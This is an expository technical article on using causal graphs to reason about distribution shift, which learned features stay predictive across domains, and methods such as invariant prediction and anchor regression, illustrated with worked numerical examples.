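# Causal graphs for distribution shift: which learned features a model should keep

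## What does a causal graph say about a change of distribution?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it meets in use. In a causal graph, each variable is a node, an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B, and the arrows never form a loop. Statisticians and computer scientists mark on the graph where the new data arise differently from the old, then use the marked graph to work out which statistical relationships carry over to the new data. Their conclusions depend on the arrows being correct, and many of the arrows are assumptions.

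The usual example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a training set in which most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. A neural network trained on it fails on easy photographs of cows on a beach, because it lowered its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

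That is a thought experiment, but the effect is real. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained an image classifier on photographs from ten wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of new photographs from the same ten places and 41.04% of photographs from nine other places in the region, although the overall mix of species was similar. When they cropped each photograph to the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. So the scenery accounts for some of the trouble, but the error still more than doubled without most of it, and lighting and camera type also differ from place to place. (The network is an old one, and the figures are no guide to current error rates.)

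### Domains and ordinary training

X is the input, here a photograph, and Y is the label, "cow" or "camel". The training distribution is the joint distribution P(X, Y) of the training examples, and the test distribution is the joint distribution of the examples the model receives after training. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a country, a hospital or a year. Many papers call it an "environment".

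A model usually computes a representation φ(X), the features it extracts from the input X, and then a final layer f turns these features into a prediction f(φ(X)). Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the examples from all training domains and picks f and φ to minimize the average loss, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the model's accuracy on a domain whose distribution differs from that of the training data. Arjovsky and colleagues set a stricter target, the expected loss in the worst domain that could arise.

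Some arithmetic shows how ERM fails. In the example by Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cow pictures in one country show the cow on grass, and 90% do in another. Suppose also that half the pictures in each domain show cows, that every animal not on grass is on sand, and that the camels are split between grass and sand as in the table. The third row is an invented coast where both animals mostly stand on sand.

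| Domain | Cows on grass | Camels on grass | Cows among all animals on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training country | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Second training country | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Coast (test) | 30% | 30% | 50% |

The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right for 85% of the pooled training photographs if the two countries supply equal numbers. On the coast it is right half the time. A rule based on the animal's shape would do better everywhere, but shape is harder to compute from pixels than colour. Pooling also discards the difference between the countries, so the loss does not penalize a rule for relying on an association that held for 80% of photographs in one country and 90% in the other.

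### Covariate, label and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers classify shifts by which part of P(X, Y) changes. Let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions in two domains.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes (P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X)), but the distribution of labels given an input does not (P₁(Y | X) = P₂(Y | X)). For example, more photographs come from beaches, but people label any given photograph as before. In label shift, the frequency of each label changes (P₁(Y) ≠ P₂(Y)), but the distribution of inputs given a label does not (P₁(X | Y) = P₂(X | Y)). For example, the new country has more camels, but its camels look the same and stand in the same places. In concept shift, the distribution of labels given an input changes (P₁(Y | X) ≠ P₂(Y | X)), as when annotators receive new instructions to label bison as "cow".

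*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) defines concept shift by that inequality alone, whereas *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley et al., 2026) also requires P(X) to stay constant. Butler and colleagues also list the case where P(X | Y) changes and P(Y) does not, for instance when a new scanner produces different-looking images of the same disease. They say that in healthcare, several parts of the distribution usually change at once.

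The type of shift also depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole photograph, the move to the coast is a covariate shift, since an annotator who can see a cow will write "cow" on grass or sand. If the input is a representation that keeps only the colour of the ground, the move is a concept shift, because the probability of "cow" given grass drops to 50%. Reddy and colleagues use the term in both senses, for X and for φ(X). A model can also fail under a pure covariate shift. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) points out that learning from finite data may favour simple functions that fit well where the training inputs are dense and badly where the new inputs lie. The green-means-cow rule is one such function.

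The formulas don't show why the distribution changed. Butler and colleagues imagine a model for predicting sepsis that fails at a second hospital. The investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently and apply the standard correction, which reweights the training patients to resemble the new ones. This barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitors that give different readings for the same patient. The right fix was to calibrate the equipment.

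### Mechanisms and interventions

A structural causal model describes how the data come about. As Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, set it out, each variable Xᵢ takes its value from an assignment

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Nᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ (the variables with arrows into it), fᵢ is a fixed function, and Nᵢ is noise, meaning everything else that affects Xᵢ. The noise terms are independent of one another. The function and the noise together give a conditional distribution P(Xᵢ | PAᵢ), which is the mechanism of Xᵢ.

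For the photographs, let S be the shape of the animal, Z the background and Y the label that an annotator writes down. Farmers keep cows on grass, so S influences Z. The annotator looks at the animal, so S influences Y. The model is

S := f_S(N_S), Z := f_Z(S, N_Z), Y := f_Y(S, N_Y),

and the graph is Z ← S → Y. The joint distribution is then the product of the mechanisms:

P(S, Z, Y) = P(S) P(Z | S) P(Y | S).

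Probability theory allows other factorizations, such as P(Z) P(S | Z) P(Y | S, Z), but only the first factorization has one factor for each process in the world.

To check which way the arrow between S and Y points, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. It could have changed an annotator's label, so the image causes that label. It could not have changed a biopsy result, which records the disease that causes the look of the skin, so a model that predicts this result from a photograph is predicting a cause from its effect. If the labels for the cows came from a breeder's register, the arrow would run from Y to S, and the shape would be an anti-causal feature, one that the label causes.

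An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. In the strictest kind, the experimenter sets a variable to a constant. Suppose a photographer in the first training country leads every animal onto sand. The assignment for Z becomes Z := sand, and the assignments for S and Y stay the same. Half of the resulting photographs show cows, as before. If we instead selected the existing photographs with sand in them, only 20% would show cows. Softer interventions change the function or the noise without fixing the value. Most differences between domains are of this kind. For example, animals on the coast stand on sand more often, but not always.

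The assumption that the other mechanisms stay the same is usually called modularity. The economist Trygve Haavelmo stated an early version of it in 1943. Schölkopf and colleagues give a stronger version, the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which changing one mechanism does not change another, and knowing one gives no information about another. The variables themselves may still be strongly dependent, as cows and grass are. Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes differs between the countries, but the temperature at a given altitude is nearly the same because the physics is the same. The reverse conditional, altitude given temperature, is not stable in this way. They also hypothesize that small changes of distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms.

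Neither claim follows from probability theory. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) defends the first as a sensible default. If X causes Y and P(X) changes, assume that P(Y | X) stayed the same when nothing suggests otherwise, because the alternatives often require two mechanisms to change in ways that happen to match. The default can fail in the cow example. If annotators overlook brown cows on brown sand, the move to the coast also changes P(Y | S). In that case, the graph was missing an arrow from Z to Y.

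### The domain as a node

The next step is to put the domain into the graph as a node E, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism differs between domains. For the two countries and the coast the graph becomes

E → Z ← S → Y,

and the factorization becomes P(S, Z, Y | E) = P(S) P(Z | S, E) P(Y | S). Only the factor for the background depends on E.

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) formalize this by drawing a square node pointing at each variable whose function or noise distribution *might* differ between two populations. The researcher therefore assumes that any variable without such an arrow has the same mechanism in both. For example, a researcher who draws no arrow from E to Y claims that annotators everywhere label a given shape in the same way. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that this knowledge is harder to get than the knowledge needed to draw the graph for one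 population. A cautious researcher could draw an arrow from E to every variable, but could then assume no shared mechanism and so learn nothing about the new population from the old data.

The right way to use the same data can depend on which variable the arrow points to. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers measure the effect of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people score differently on language skill. Age influences both language skill and the outcome, but skill does not influence the outcome. The Los Angeles result carries over unchanged if the cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers merely acquire the skill at a different age, but it needs reweighting if the age distributions differ. Because the researchers did not record age, they cannot tell from the observed distributions which case they are in.

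Authors differ on whether E is an ordinary random variable. Butler and colleagues treat it as an index with no probabilities attached, while *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) treats it as a random variable with known causal relations, which turns several data sets into one. The choice matters little for reading the graph.

### Reading independences off the graph

The rule for reading independence from a causal graph is d-separation. Two variables can be dependent only if an open path connects them. A path may follow arrows in either direction. Every path with more than one arrow consists of overlapping three-node pieces, each with one of three forms.

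In a chain, A → B → C, A influences C through B. For example, rain makes the ground green, and green ground makes green pixels. Rainfall helps to predict the pixels, but it adds no information once the state of the ground is known. Conditioning on B (comparing only cases with the same value of B) blocks the path from A to C.

In a fork, A ← B → C, the middle node is a common cause. For example, the animal in a photograph influences both the background and the label, so grass and the label "cow" are correlated across the whole training set. Conditioning on B blocks the path, as it does in a chain, so the correlation disappears among photographs of cows alone. Because chains and forks imply the same independences, we cannot tell which way the arrows point from data on the three variables alone.

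In a collider, A → B ← C, A and C are independent, but conditioning on B, or on anything B influences, makes them dependent. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two independent coins and a witness who reports that at least one shows tails. Given that report, if the first coin shows heads, the second must show tails.

A set of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in the set, or a collider where neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given that set, whatever the functions and the noise are. If a path is open, the two variables may be dependent, but need not be.

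In the four-node graph E → Z ← S → Y, whether the label is independent of the domain depends on the only path between them, which has a collider at Z and a fork at S.

- Given nothing, the collider blocks the path, so P(Y) is the same in every domain. In the table, half the animals are cows throughout.
- Given Z alone, the collider opens and nothing else blocks the path. P(Y | Z) can vary, and for grass it does: 80%, 90%, 50%.
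- Given S alone, both the fork and the collider block the path. P(Y | S) is the same everywhere.
- Given S and Z together, the collider is open but the fork at S still blocks the path, so P(Y | S, Z) is the same everywhere too.

The second and fourth lines explain why the move to the coast was a concept shift for the background and a covariate shift for the whole photograph, which also shows the animal.

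The arrows from E depend on what changes between domains. If the new country also has more camels, E points at S, and P(Y) varies through the chain E → S → Y. Conditioning on S blocks that chain, so P(Y | S) stays the same. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) studies a related case, in which the domain acts only on the causes of the label and the label also has effects. If the annotators' instructions change, E points directly at Y, and no set of variables can block that arrow.

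The analysis so far treats shape and background as variables that have already been measured, but a camera records pixels. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) uses the same example to point out that such causal assumptions are unlikely to hold for the pixels of a cow photograph, though they might hold for the underlying latent variables.

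## How does a graph sort the hidden factors behind an input?

A single pixel is unlikely to cause an image's label. The middle pixel may show part of a cow in one photograph and part of a fence in the next, and changing its colour would not change the annotator's label. Earlier work on causal prediction drew arrows from the measured inputs to the label, which is reasonable for inputs like age or blood pressure. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Causal Invariant Model*, argue that such arrows make little sense for raw images, and draw them from latent factors instead.

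A latent factor is a property that shapes the data but that nobody recorded. There are too many to list. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) make this point about text, where topic, tone and quality of writing are only a few of the factors. They therefore group the factors by their causal relations and ignore what each one means. The simplest grouping has two nodes. S contains the factors that are parents of the label, and Z contains the factors that shape the input but are not parents of the label.

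### The Latent Causal Invariant Model

Sun and colleagues build their graph, LaCIM, in three steps.

The hidden factors S and Z together produce the input X, but S alone produces the label Y. In a photograph, S might be the outline of the animal, and Z the background, the light and the viewpoint. The graph has no arrow from Z to Y because changing the background does not change which animal is in the photograph. Slides for the later version of the paper, *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts*, use the example of a husky, which does not become a wolf when it is in snow.

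The graph also has no arrow between X and Y. Sun and colleagues have in mind cases such as a clinician who records a patient's disease status while carrying out the ultrasound. This assumption fits less well when an annotator labels finished photographs, because the label then depends on the image. The arrow from S to Y is still a good approximation if the photograph shows S clearly.

The second step explains why S and Z go together in the data although neither causes the other. Sun and colleagues add an unobserved common cause U, with arrows to both. In the third step they add the domain E, with arrows to U, S and Z. (They write C for U and D for E.) The arrow from E to U means that the confounder can have a different distribution in each domain, and the arrows from E to S and Z mean that it can have different effects. The full model is

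U := f_U(E, N_U), S := f_S(U, E, N_S), Z := f_Z(U, E, N_Z),

X := f_X(S, Z, N_X), Y := f_Y(S, N_Y),

and the joint distribution in a domain is

P(U, S, Z, X, Y | E) = P(U | E) P(S | U, E) P(Z | U, E) P(X | S, Z) P(Y | S).

The first three factors contain E and may change. The last two, which describe the arrows into X and Y, are the invariant mechanisms. Sun and colleagues argue that they are invariant because these arrows follow physical law. This argument is stronger for the camera than for the annotator, because the annotator's instructions can change.

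Ordinary training estimates P(Y | X), which is not one of the invariant factors. If the image leaves some doubt about S, the best guess depends on how S and Z are related in that domain. Sun and colleagues therefore first infer S from the image using P(X | S, Z), then predict the label from S. This requires a model that can tell S from Z, and their theorem on when it can assumes sufficiently varied training domains.

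### Cats and dogs on snow and grass

In the paper's example, the task is to tell cats from dogs in photos taken on snow or grass. The domain is the photographer. U is the time and weather of an outing, S is the animal's appearance, and Z is the ground. A photographer with fixed habits may photograph mostly dogs on grass on sunny mornings and mostly cats on snow on snowy evenings.

As an invented example, suppose that 90% of the animals are on grass on sunny mornings and 10% on snowy evenings. Suppose also that these percentages are the same for cats and dogs, and that every outing yields the same number of photographs.

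| Photographer | Sunny mornings among outings | Dogs among animals, sunny mornings | Dogs among animals, snowy evenings | Dogs among animals on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| Ben | 10% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Carla | 50% | 20% | 80% | 26% |

Anna and Ben differ only in how often they go out on sunny mornings, so P(U) changes between them. Carla goes out as often as Anna but meets dogs on snowy evenings, which changes P(S | U). A classifier that learned "grass means dog" from Anna's photographs would do no better than chance on Ben's grass pictures and would usually be wrong on Carla's. All three people give the label "dog" to an animal that looks like a dog.

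The association also disappears if we compare only photographs from one kind of outing. On Anna's sunny mornings, 80% of the animals are dogs, whether they are on grass or on snow. So a record of the weather would help a lot, but there is no such record in LaCIM's setting.

### When the label produces the features

LaCIM assumes that the image contains something to put in S. Veitch and colleagues give an example where the input has no such part, in which a model predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. The rating records the reviewer's opinion of the film, and that opinion shapes the text, so the label is a cause of the input and the text contains no causes of the label. A model allowed to use only the causes of the label would have no features to use.

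Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, draw a graph for such cases:

Y ← U → Z, Y → X ← Z.

Here Z stands for the factors whose association with the label can vary. For the reviews, Z could be the film's genre and U the kind of person who writes reviews, since fans of romantic comedies may rate all films higher than horror fans do. Jiang and Veitch let only the distribution of U change between domains and hold P(X, Y, Z | U) fixed. In the earlier example, they would allow for Ben but not for Carla. Because they rule out more shifts than LaCIM does, their predictor can safely use some of the label's effects.

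Their predictor g keeps the part of X that Z does not affect. In a film review, this means wording that would have been the same if the film had belonged to another genre, such as "a waste of money". The predictor drops the actors' names. It also drops a word like "scary", which is influenced by the rating but is praise for a horror film and a complaint about a cartoon. Formally, g(X(z)) = g(X(z′)) for all z and z′, where X(z) is the text we would have seen had Z been z. Veitch and colleagues call this counterfactual invariance. Jiang and Veitch also assume that the kept part of the input has no effect on the rest, as when a photographer changes the object but not the background.

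The distribution of the kept part given the label is the same in every domain. The distribution of the label given the kept part still changes if the new domain has more five-star ratings, which can happen because U points at Y. Jiang and Veitch therefore limit their guarantee to the case where P(Y) is the same in every domain. In that case, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss in one training domain also has the lowest in all of them. If P(Y) varies, they expect such a predictor to help but do not guarantee that it is the best.

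They do not discard the rest of the input. A second function h computes features from the part that Z affects, and in domain E the prediction is

f_E(X) = g(X) + M_E h(X),

where the outputs are scores that the model then converts into probabilities. M_E is a linear map fitted to that domain, while g and h stay fixed. On a new site where horror fans are the generous ones, the genre words still help to predict the rating, but with different weights. A linear map needs few examples, so a small number of labelled reviews from the new site may be enough.

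### How a non-causal feature comes to go with the label

A confounder is only one explanation for such an association. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, distinguish three explanations: the label causes the feature, the two have a common cause, or the way people collected the sample created the association. The example of cows on grass has a fourth explanation, a link through S.

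Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, is the standard example of a label that causes a feature. Researchers choose each digit's colour based on its label, and vary how closely colour follows the label across domains.

Veitch and colleagues illustrate a common cause with product reviews, where the label is the number of "helpful" votes. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and people who buy books may also give more votes. Positive reviews then get more votes across the shop, even if nobody finds them more helpful. This association changes if the shop sells fewer books.

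To illustrate selection, they imagine a training set that contains only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, horror is correlated with high scores in the sample, even if genre and score are unrelated among all films. Inclusion in the sample is a collider, and restricting the data to these films conditions on it. A model trained on this sample would overrate obscure horror films.

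A link through S can arise without a hidden cause or a biased sample. In the cow example, S affects both Z and Y, but Z can also affect Y through S. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful. Veitch and colleagues say that whether a model should ignore enthusiasm in that case depends on what the model is for. They call an association "purely spurious" only if, once we know Z, the part of the text that Z does not affect contains all of the text's information about the label.

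Kaur and colleagues also include features that have no association with the label. For example, hospitals stain tissue slides differently, and a model can fail on a stain it has never seen even if staining was unrelated to the diagnosis.

The data can show whether a feature is independent of the label, but the other types are harder to tell apart. Kaur and colleagues give a test for the case where all the relevant features are recorded and of the same type, and the domain is unrelated to S. If the label is independent of the domain given the feature, the relationship comes from selection. If not, but the input is independent of the domain given the feature and the label, the label causes the feature. Otherwise, the two share a common cause. When the domain is related to S, as it is in LaCIM, no test on the observed data can separate these three types, so someone who knows where the data came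 from has to decide. Kaur and colleagues say this is still much easier than drawing the full graph.

### Fully and partially informative features

These graphs also differ in whether Z adds information about the label once we know S. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) sorts data sets on this basis. It counts features φ(X) as invariant if they help predict the label and the expected label given φ(X) is the same in every domain. Invariant features are fully informative if, in every domain, the label is independent of the input given those features (Y ⊥ X | φ(X)). Otherwise, they are partially informative.

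In the paper's simplest fully informative example, the label, S and Z are all binary. The label equals S, and Z matches S more than half the time, at a rate that varies by domain. Z predicts the label fairly well but adds no information once S is known, as in the example of cows on grass.

Now suppose that the label Y agrees with S only 75% of the time, and that Z follows the label, agreeing with it 90% of the time. Given S = 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 75%. It rises to 96% if we also learn that Z = 1, and falls to 25% if we learn that Z = 0. Because S leaves some uncertainty about Y, using Z improves a model's predictions as long as the domain stays the same. In a domain where Z agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the probability that Y = 1 given S = 1 and Z = 1 is 25%, so a model that learned to rely on Z does worse than one that uses only S.

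Colored MNIST has two versions. If the researchers corrupt some labels at random before choosing the colours, the colour contains information about the final label that the shape of the digit does not. If they don't corrupt the labels, the shape is fully informative about the label.

Ahuja and colleagues think most data sets labeled by humans are fully informative, because annotators look at the object and ignore the background. They make an exception for blurred objects, where an annotator may use the background instead. They count the wildlife-camera photographs of Beery and colleagues as fully informative, assuming the annotators did not need the background. That assumption is plausible for a clear picture of a coyote but less so for a dark shape at the edge of the frame.

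In LaCIM, S is fully informative to the extent that the image reveals it. The part of the input that Jiang and Veitch keep is usually only partially informative because the rest of the text also depends on the rating, so the correction M_E h(X) can improve on g(X) alone.

Later work on network-shaped data such as molecules keeps these terms and adds a case in which S and Z are independent. *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Gui, Liu and colleagues, 2023) takes S to be the group of atoms that determines a molecule's property and Z to be the rest of the molecule. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) uses the same three cases. Gui and colleagues argue that training can link Z to the label Y even when S and Z are independent,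 because the model conditions on the input X, which is a collider on the path Y ← S → X ← Z. This can happen only if X doesn't reveal S exactly. Otherwise, conditioning on X also fixes S, which blocks the path.

### Is confounding or selection the better default?

Reddy and colleagues regard hidden confounding as the usual source of shift. They compare three small graphs relating a hidden variable U, the input X and the label Y. A change in U produces label shift in U → Y → X and covariate shift in U → X → Y. In the third graph, U affects both X and Y directly. They think this case is the most common because data sets omit many relevant variables, due to privacy, measurement error or a failure to collect them. Here P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can all change together. Only P(X, Y | U) stays the same, and U is hidden. This is more pessimistic than LaCIM's assumption that U affects the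 label only through S. If LaCIM's graph had an extra arrow from U to Y, even P(Y | S) could change.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, argue that the spurious correlation comes from a collider rather than a common cause. The collider is the representation that the model learns, not the selection of a sample, as with the films that have 100 reviews. Training builds this representation from the image's features with the help of the labels, so both the label and the spurious feature have arrows into it, and conditioning on it links them.

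Qin and colleagues draw their evidence from coloured digits. In the training set, 90% of the zeros are red and 90% of the ones are green. An ERM model scores above 95% when the test digits follow the same colouring, and far lower when their colour and label are unrelated. They reason that if the common-cause graph were right, nothing would confound the digit's shape and its label, so the relation between them would be stable and the model should have generalized. Since it did not, they conclude that the graph is wrong.

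A stable relation between shape and label means that a model that uses shape will transfer, but ERM can still use colour, which predicts the label well in training under either graph. A model trained on Anna's photographs, which have a common cause, could therefore fail in the same way.

Qin and colleagues' claim that the remedy depends on the choice of graph is better supported. In their collider graph, comparing only digits of the same colour blocks the spurious path between shape and label. In their common-cause graph, where the model computes both shape and colour from the image, the same comparison opens a path (shape ← image → colour ← U → label) and introduces a bias.

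A default may be unnecessary. A minimum of 100 reviews is a written rule, and a shop has records of how many books it sells. Where such records exist, they are better evidence about the graph than a general view of where spurious associations come from.

| Graph | Example | What is invariant | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z independent of S: S → Y, E → Z | Molecules with the same active group and different backbones | Y given S | Z |
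| Link through S: Y ← S → Z ← E | Cows on grass | Y given S | Z given S |
| Label causes the feature: S → Y → Z ← E | Coloured digits with some corrupted labels | Y given S | Z given Y |
| LaCIM: S ← U → Z, S → Y, and S and Z produce X | Cats and dogs on snow or grass | Y given S; X given S and Z | U and its effects on S and Z |
| Anti-causal: Y ← U → Z, and Y and Z produce X | Star ratings and film genres, with different groups of fans | X given Y and Z; the part of X that Z does not affect, given Y | U, and through it Y and Z |
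| Selection: Y → inclusion ← Z, and Y and Z produce X | Only films with at least 100 reviews | X given Y and Z | The rule for inclusion, and with it how Y and Z go together |
| Confounder of input and label: X ← U → Y, X → Y | Household data with important variables missing | X and Y given U, which is hidden | Potentially every distribution of X and Y that we can observe |

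## Which features does the graph tell a model to keep, and why?

The standard answer is to keep the label's parents, because the distribution of the label given its parents stays the same however much the features change. This is good advice when the changes are large and could affect any feature. A model can do better by keeping more features when the changes are small or when some features have fixed mechanisms.

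### Why the parents are safe

Suppose that the features X₁, …, X_d are recorded quantities such as age or blood pressure, and that they include every parent of Y. Call the set of parents S. The domain E may change the mechanism of any feature, but not the mechanism of the label. The factorization is then

P(X₁, …, X_d, Y | E) = P(Y | S) × P(X₁ | PA₁, E) × … × P(X_d | PA_d, E).

The label comes from the assignment Y := f_Y(S, N_Y). Once the parents S have the values s, only the noise N_Y is uncertain. The parents depend on the domain and on other noise terms, but not on N_Y, because the graph has no loops and the noise terms are independent. So N_Y has the same distribution whatever the domain and the parents' values are, and P(Y | S = s, E = e) is the distribution of f_Y(s, N_Y), which does not depend on e. This relies on modularity, the assumption that f_Y and the distribution of N_Y stay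 the same while other mechanisms change.

We can also see this from the graph. A path from E that reaches Y through a parent has a chain or fork at that parent, so conditioning on the parents blocks it. A path that reaches Y through a child must contain a collider, since no arrow points into E. The collider nearest to Y on that path is a descendant of Y, and no descendant of Y can be a parent of Y, so this path is blocked too.

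Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, base a prediction method on this fact. They point out that training data can show whether P(Y | S) is the same across the training domains, but not whether it will be the same in the next one. They believe nothing useful can be said about an unseen domain without some assumption of this kind.

### The worst-case argument

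Invariance alone is a weak reason to prefer a predictor. If the average label is the same in every environment, a model that always outputs this average is also invariant but nearly useless. A stronger argument for keeping the parents is the minimax result that predicting from them gives the smallest worst-case error.

Consider all domains in which P(Y | S) is the same as in training and everything else is arbitrary. Let f_S(X) = E[Y | S] be the predictor that outputs the expected label given the parents. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that f_S minimizes

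sup_P E_P[(Y − f(X))²]

over all predictors f, where the supremum runs over these domains.

No rival predictor f has a lower worst-case error than f_S. For any domain P, we can construct a second domain P′ in which the parents are distributed as in P but every other feature is a random number unrelated to anything else. Those other features don't help predict the target in P′, so f cannot beat f_S there. Since f_S ignores them, its error is the same in P′ as in P. The error of f in P′ is therefore at least as large as the error of f_S in P.

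This argument needs several conditions, each of which can fail.

- The label's mechanism must stay the same. It changes if, say, a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis.
- The features must include all the parents. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, recall a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The hospital had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which the model's features did not include. The prediction would be dangerous if doctors used it to decide whom to admit. An unrecorded common cause of a feature and the label can also break this condition.
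- The training domains must cover the parents' values. P(Y | S) may be the same for old and young patients, but a model trained only on young patients has no data on it for the old ones. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, make this coverage an explicit assumption. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assume a linear relation instead, which extends beyond the observed values.
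- The changes must be able to take any form and size. The proof relies on a domain in which all the other features are pure noise. If no such domain will ever arise, a rival may have the smaller worst case.
- The worst case must be what matters. Someone who wants a low average error over the likely domains may prefer another predictor.
- If the parents are latent, the model must be able to recover them from the input. A blurred photograph can make this impossible.

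### When the parents lose

A three-variable example shows how large a change has to be before the parents win. Let X₁ be the only parent of the label and X₂ an effect of it:

X₁ ~ N(0, 1), Y = X₁ + N_Y, X₂ = bY + N₂.

Both noise terms are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. For instance, X₁ could be exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of a disease, and X₂ a symptom. The coefficient b is 1 in training and may differ in a new domain.

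The parent predictor outputs X₁. Its error is Y − X₁ = N_Y, so its mean squared error is 1 for every b.

Ordinary regression on the training data uses both features. Given X₁, the label has mean X₁ and variance 1. At b = 1 the symptom is a second measurement of the label, also with variance 1. The best prediction gives them equal weight and outputs (X₁ + X₂)/2. In a domain with coefficient b, the error is

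Y − (X₁ + X₂)/2 = [(1 − b)X₁ + (2 − b)N_Y − N₂]/2.

The three terms are independent and have variance 1 before scaling, so the mean squared error is

((1 − b)² + (2 − b)² + 1)/4.

The last column of the table shows 1/(1 + b²), the error of the best predictor when the new b is known.

| b in the new domain | Parent predictor X₁ | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | Best predictor for that b |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
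| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The two fixed predictors perform equally well where (1 − b)² + (2 − b)² = 3, at b = (3 ± √5)/2, or about 0.38 and 2.62. Between these values, regression on both features predicts better, so the model should use the symptom even if its response to the disease halves or doubles. The parent predictor is better only if the symptom nearly stops responding to the disease, responds in the opposite direction, or becomes much more sensitive to it.

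Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the pattern in the first and last columns holds generally for linear models with normal noise. A predictor that doesn't use the unstable relationships has the same error in every domain. It matches the best possible predictor where the unstable coefficients are zero. If there is only one such coefficient, the best possible error falls towards zero as that coefficient grows in either direction. So ignoring an unstable feature loses the most accuracy in the domains where that feature is most informative. At b = −1, the symptom is as informative as it was in training, but with the sign reversed.

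The comparison also depends on which domains are likely. If b varies around its training value of 1 with standard deviation σ, the average error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 is (1 + σ²)/2, so the parent predictor has a lower average error only if σ exceeds 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a version of this model with several parents, in which training and test coefficients come from the same distribution. If that distribution has mean zero, regression on the pooled data is never better on average than using the parents. If it has another mean, using the parents is better on average once the coefficients vary enough.

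In a simulation by Subbaswamy and colleagues with a training coefficient of 5, the predictor that used the unstable feature did better on average until the standard deviation reached about 3.1, but its worst error was larger at every level of variation they tried. The data sets in use may well fall below such thresholds, since Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, found that using all the features beat using only the causal ones on each of 16 real prediction tasks.

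### Anchor regression

A modeller who expects moderate changes can choose a predictor that lies between these two. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for linear models. It needs an "anchor" A, a variable with no arrows into it that accounts for differences within the training data, such as the hospital or the experimental batch.

Let R be the residual, the label minus the prediction. When A is the domain, anchor regression splits R into its average in each domain, E[R | A], and the remainder. It then minimizes

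E[(R − E[R | A])²] + γ E[(E[R | A])²].

At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error. A larger γ penalizes predictors that are systematically too high in one domain and too low in another.

To apply this to the example, keep b at 1 and let each domain add a constant t to the symptom, as a differently calibrated instrument would: X₂ = Y + t + N₂. Suppose there are two training domains of equal size, with t = 1 and t = −1. A predictor that puts weight w on X₂ and 1 − w on X₁ has the residual (1 − w)N_Y − wN₂ − wt. The average residual in a domain is −wt, so the objective is

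(1 − w)² + w² + γw².

This is also the predictor's mean squared error in a domain where t² = γ. Minimizing the objective therefore gives the lowest worst-case error over all shifts of size up to √γ. The solution is w = 1/(2 + γ).

| γ | Weight on X₂ | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 1 | Error at t = 2 | Error at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 1/3 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
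| 4 | 1/6 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Infinite (parent only) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As γ grows, the weight on the symptom shrinks to zero, leaving only the parent predictor. Ordinary regression is already robust to shifts as large as those in the training data, because it was fitted to them.

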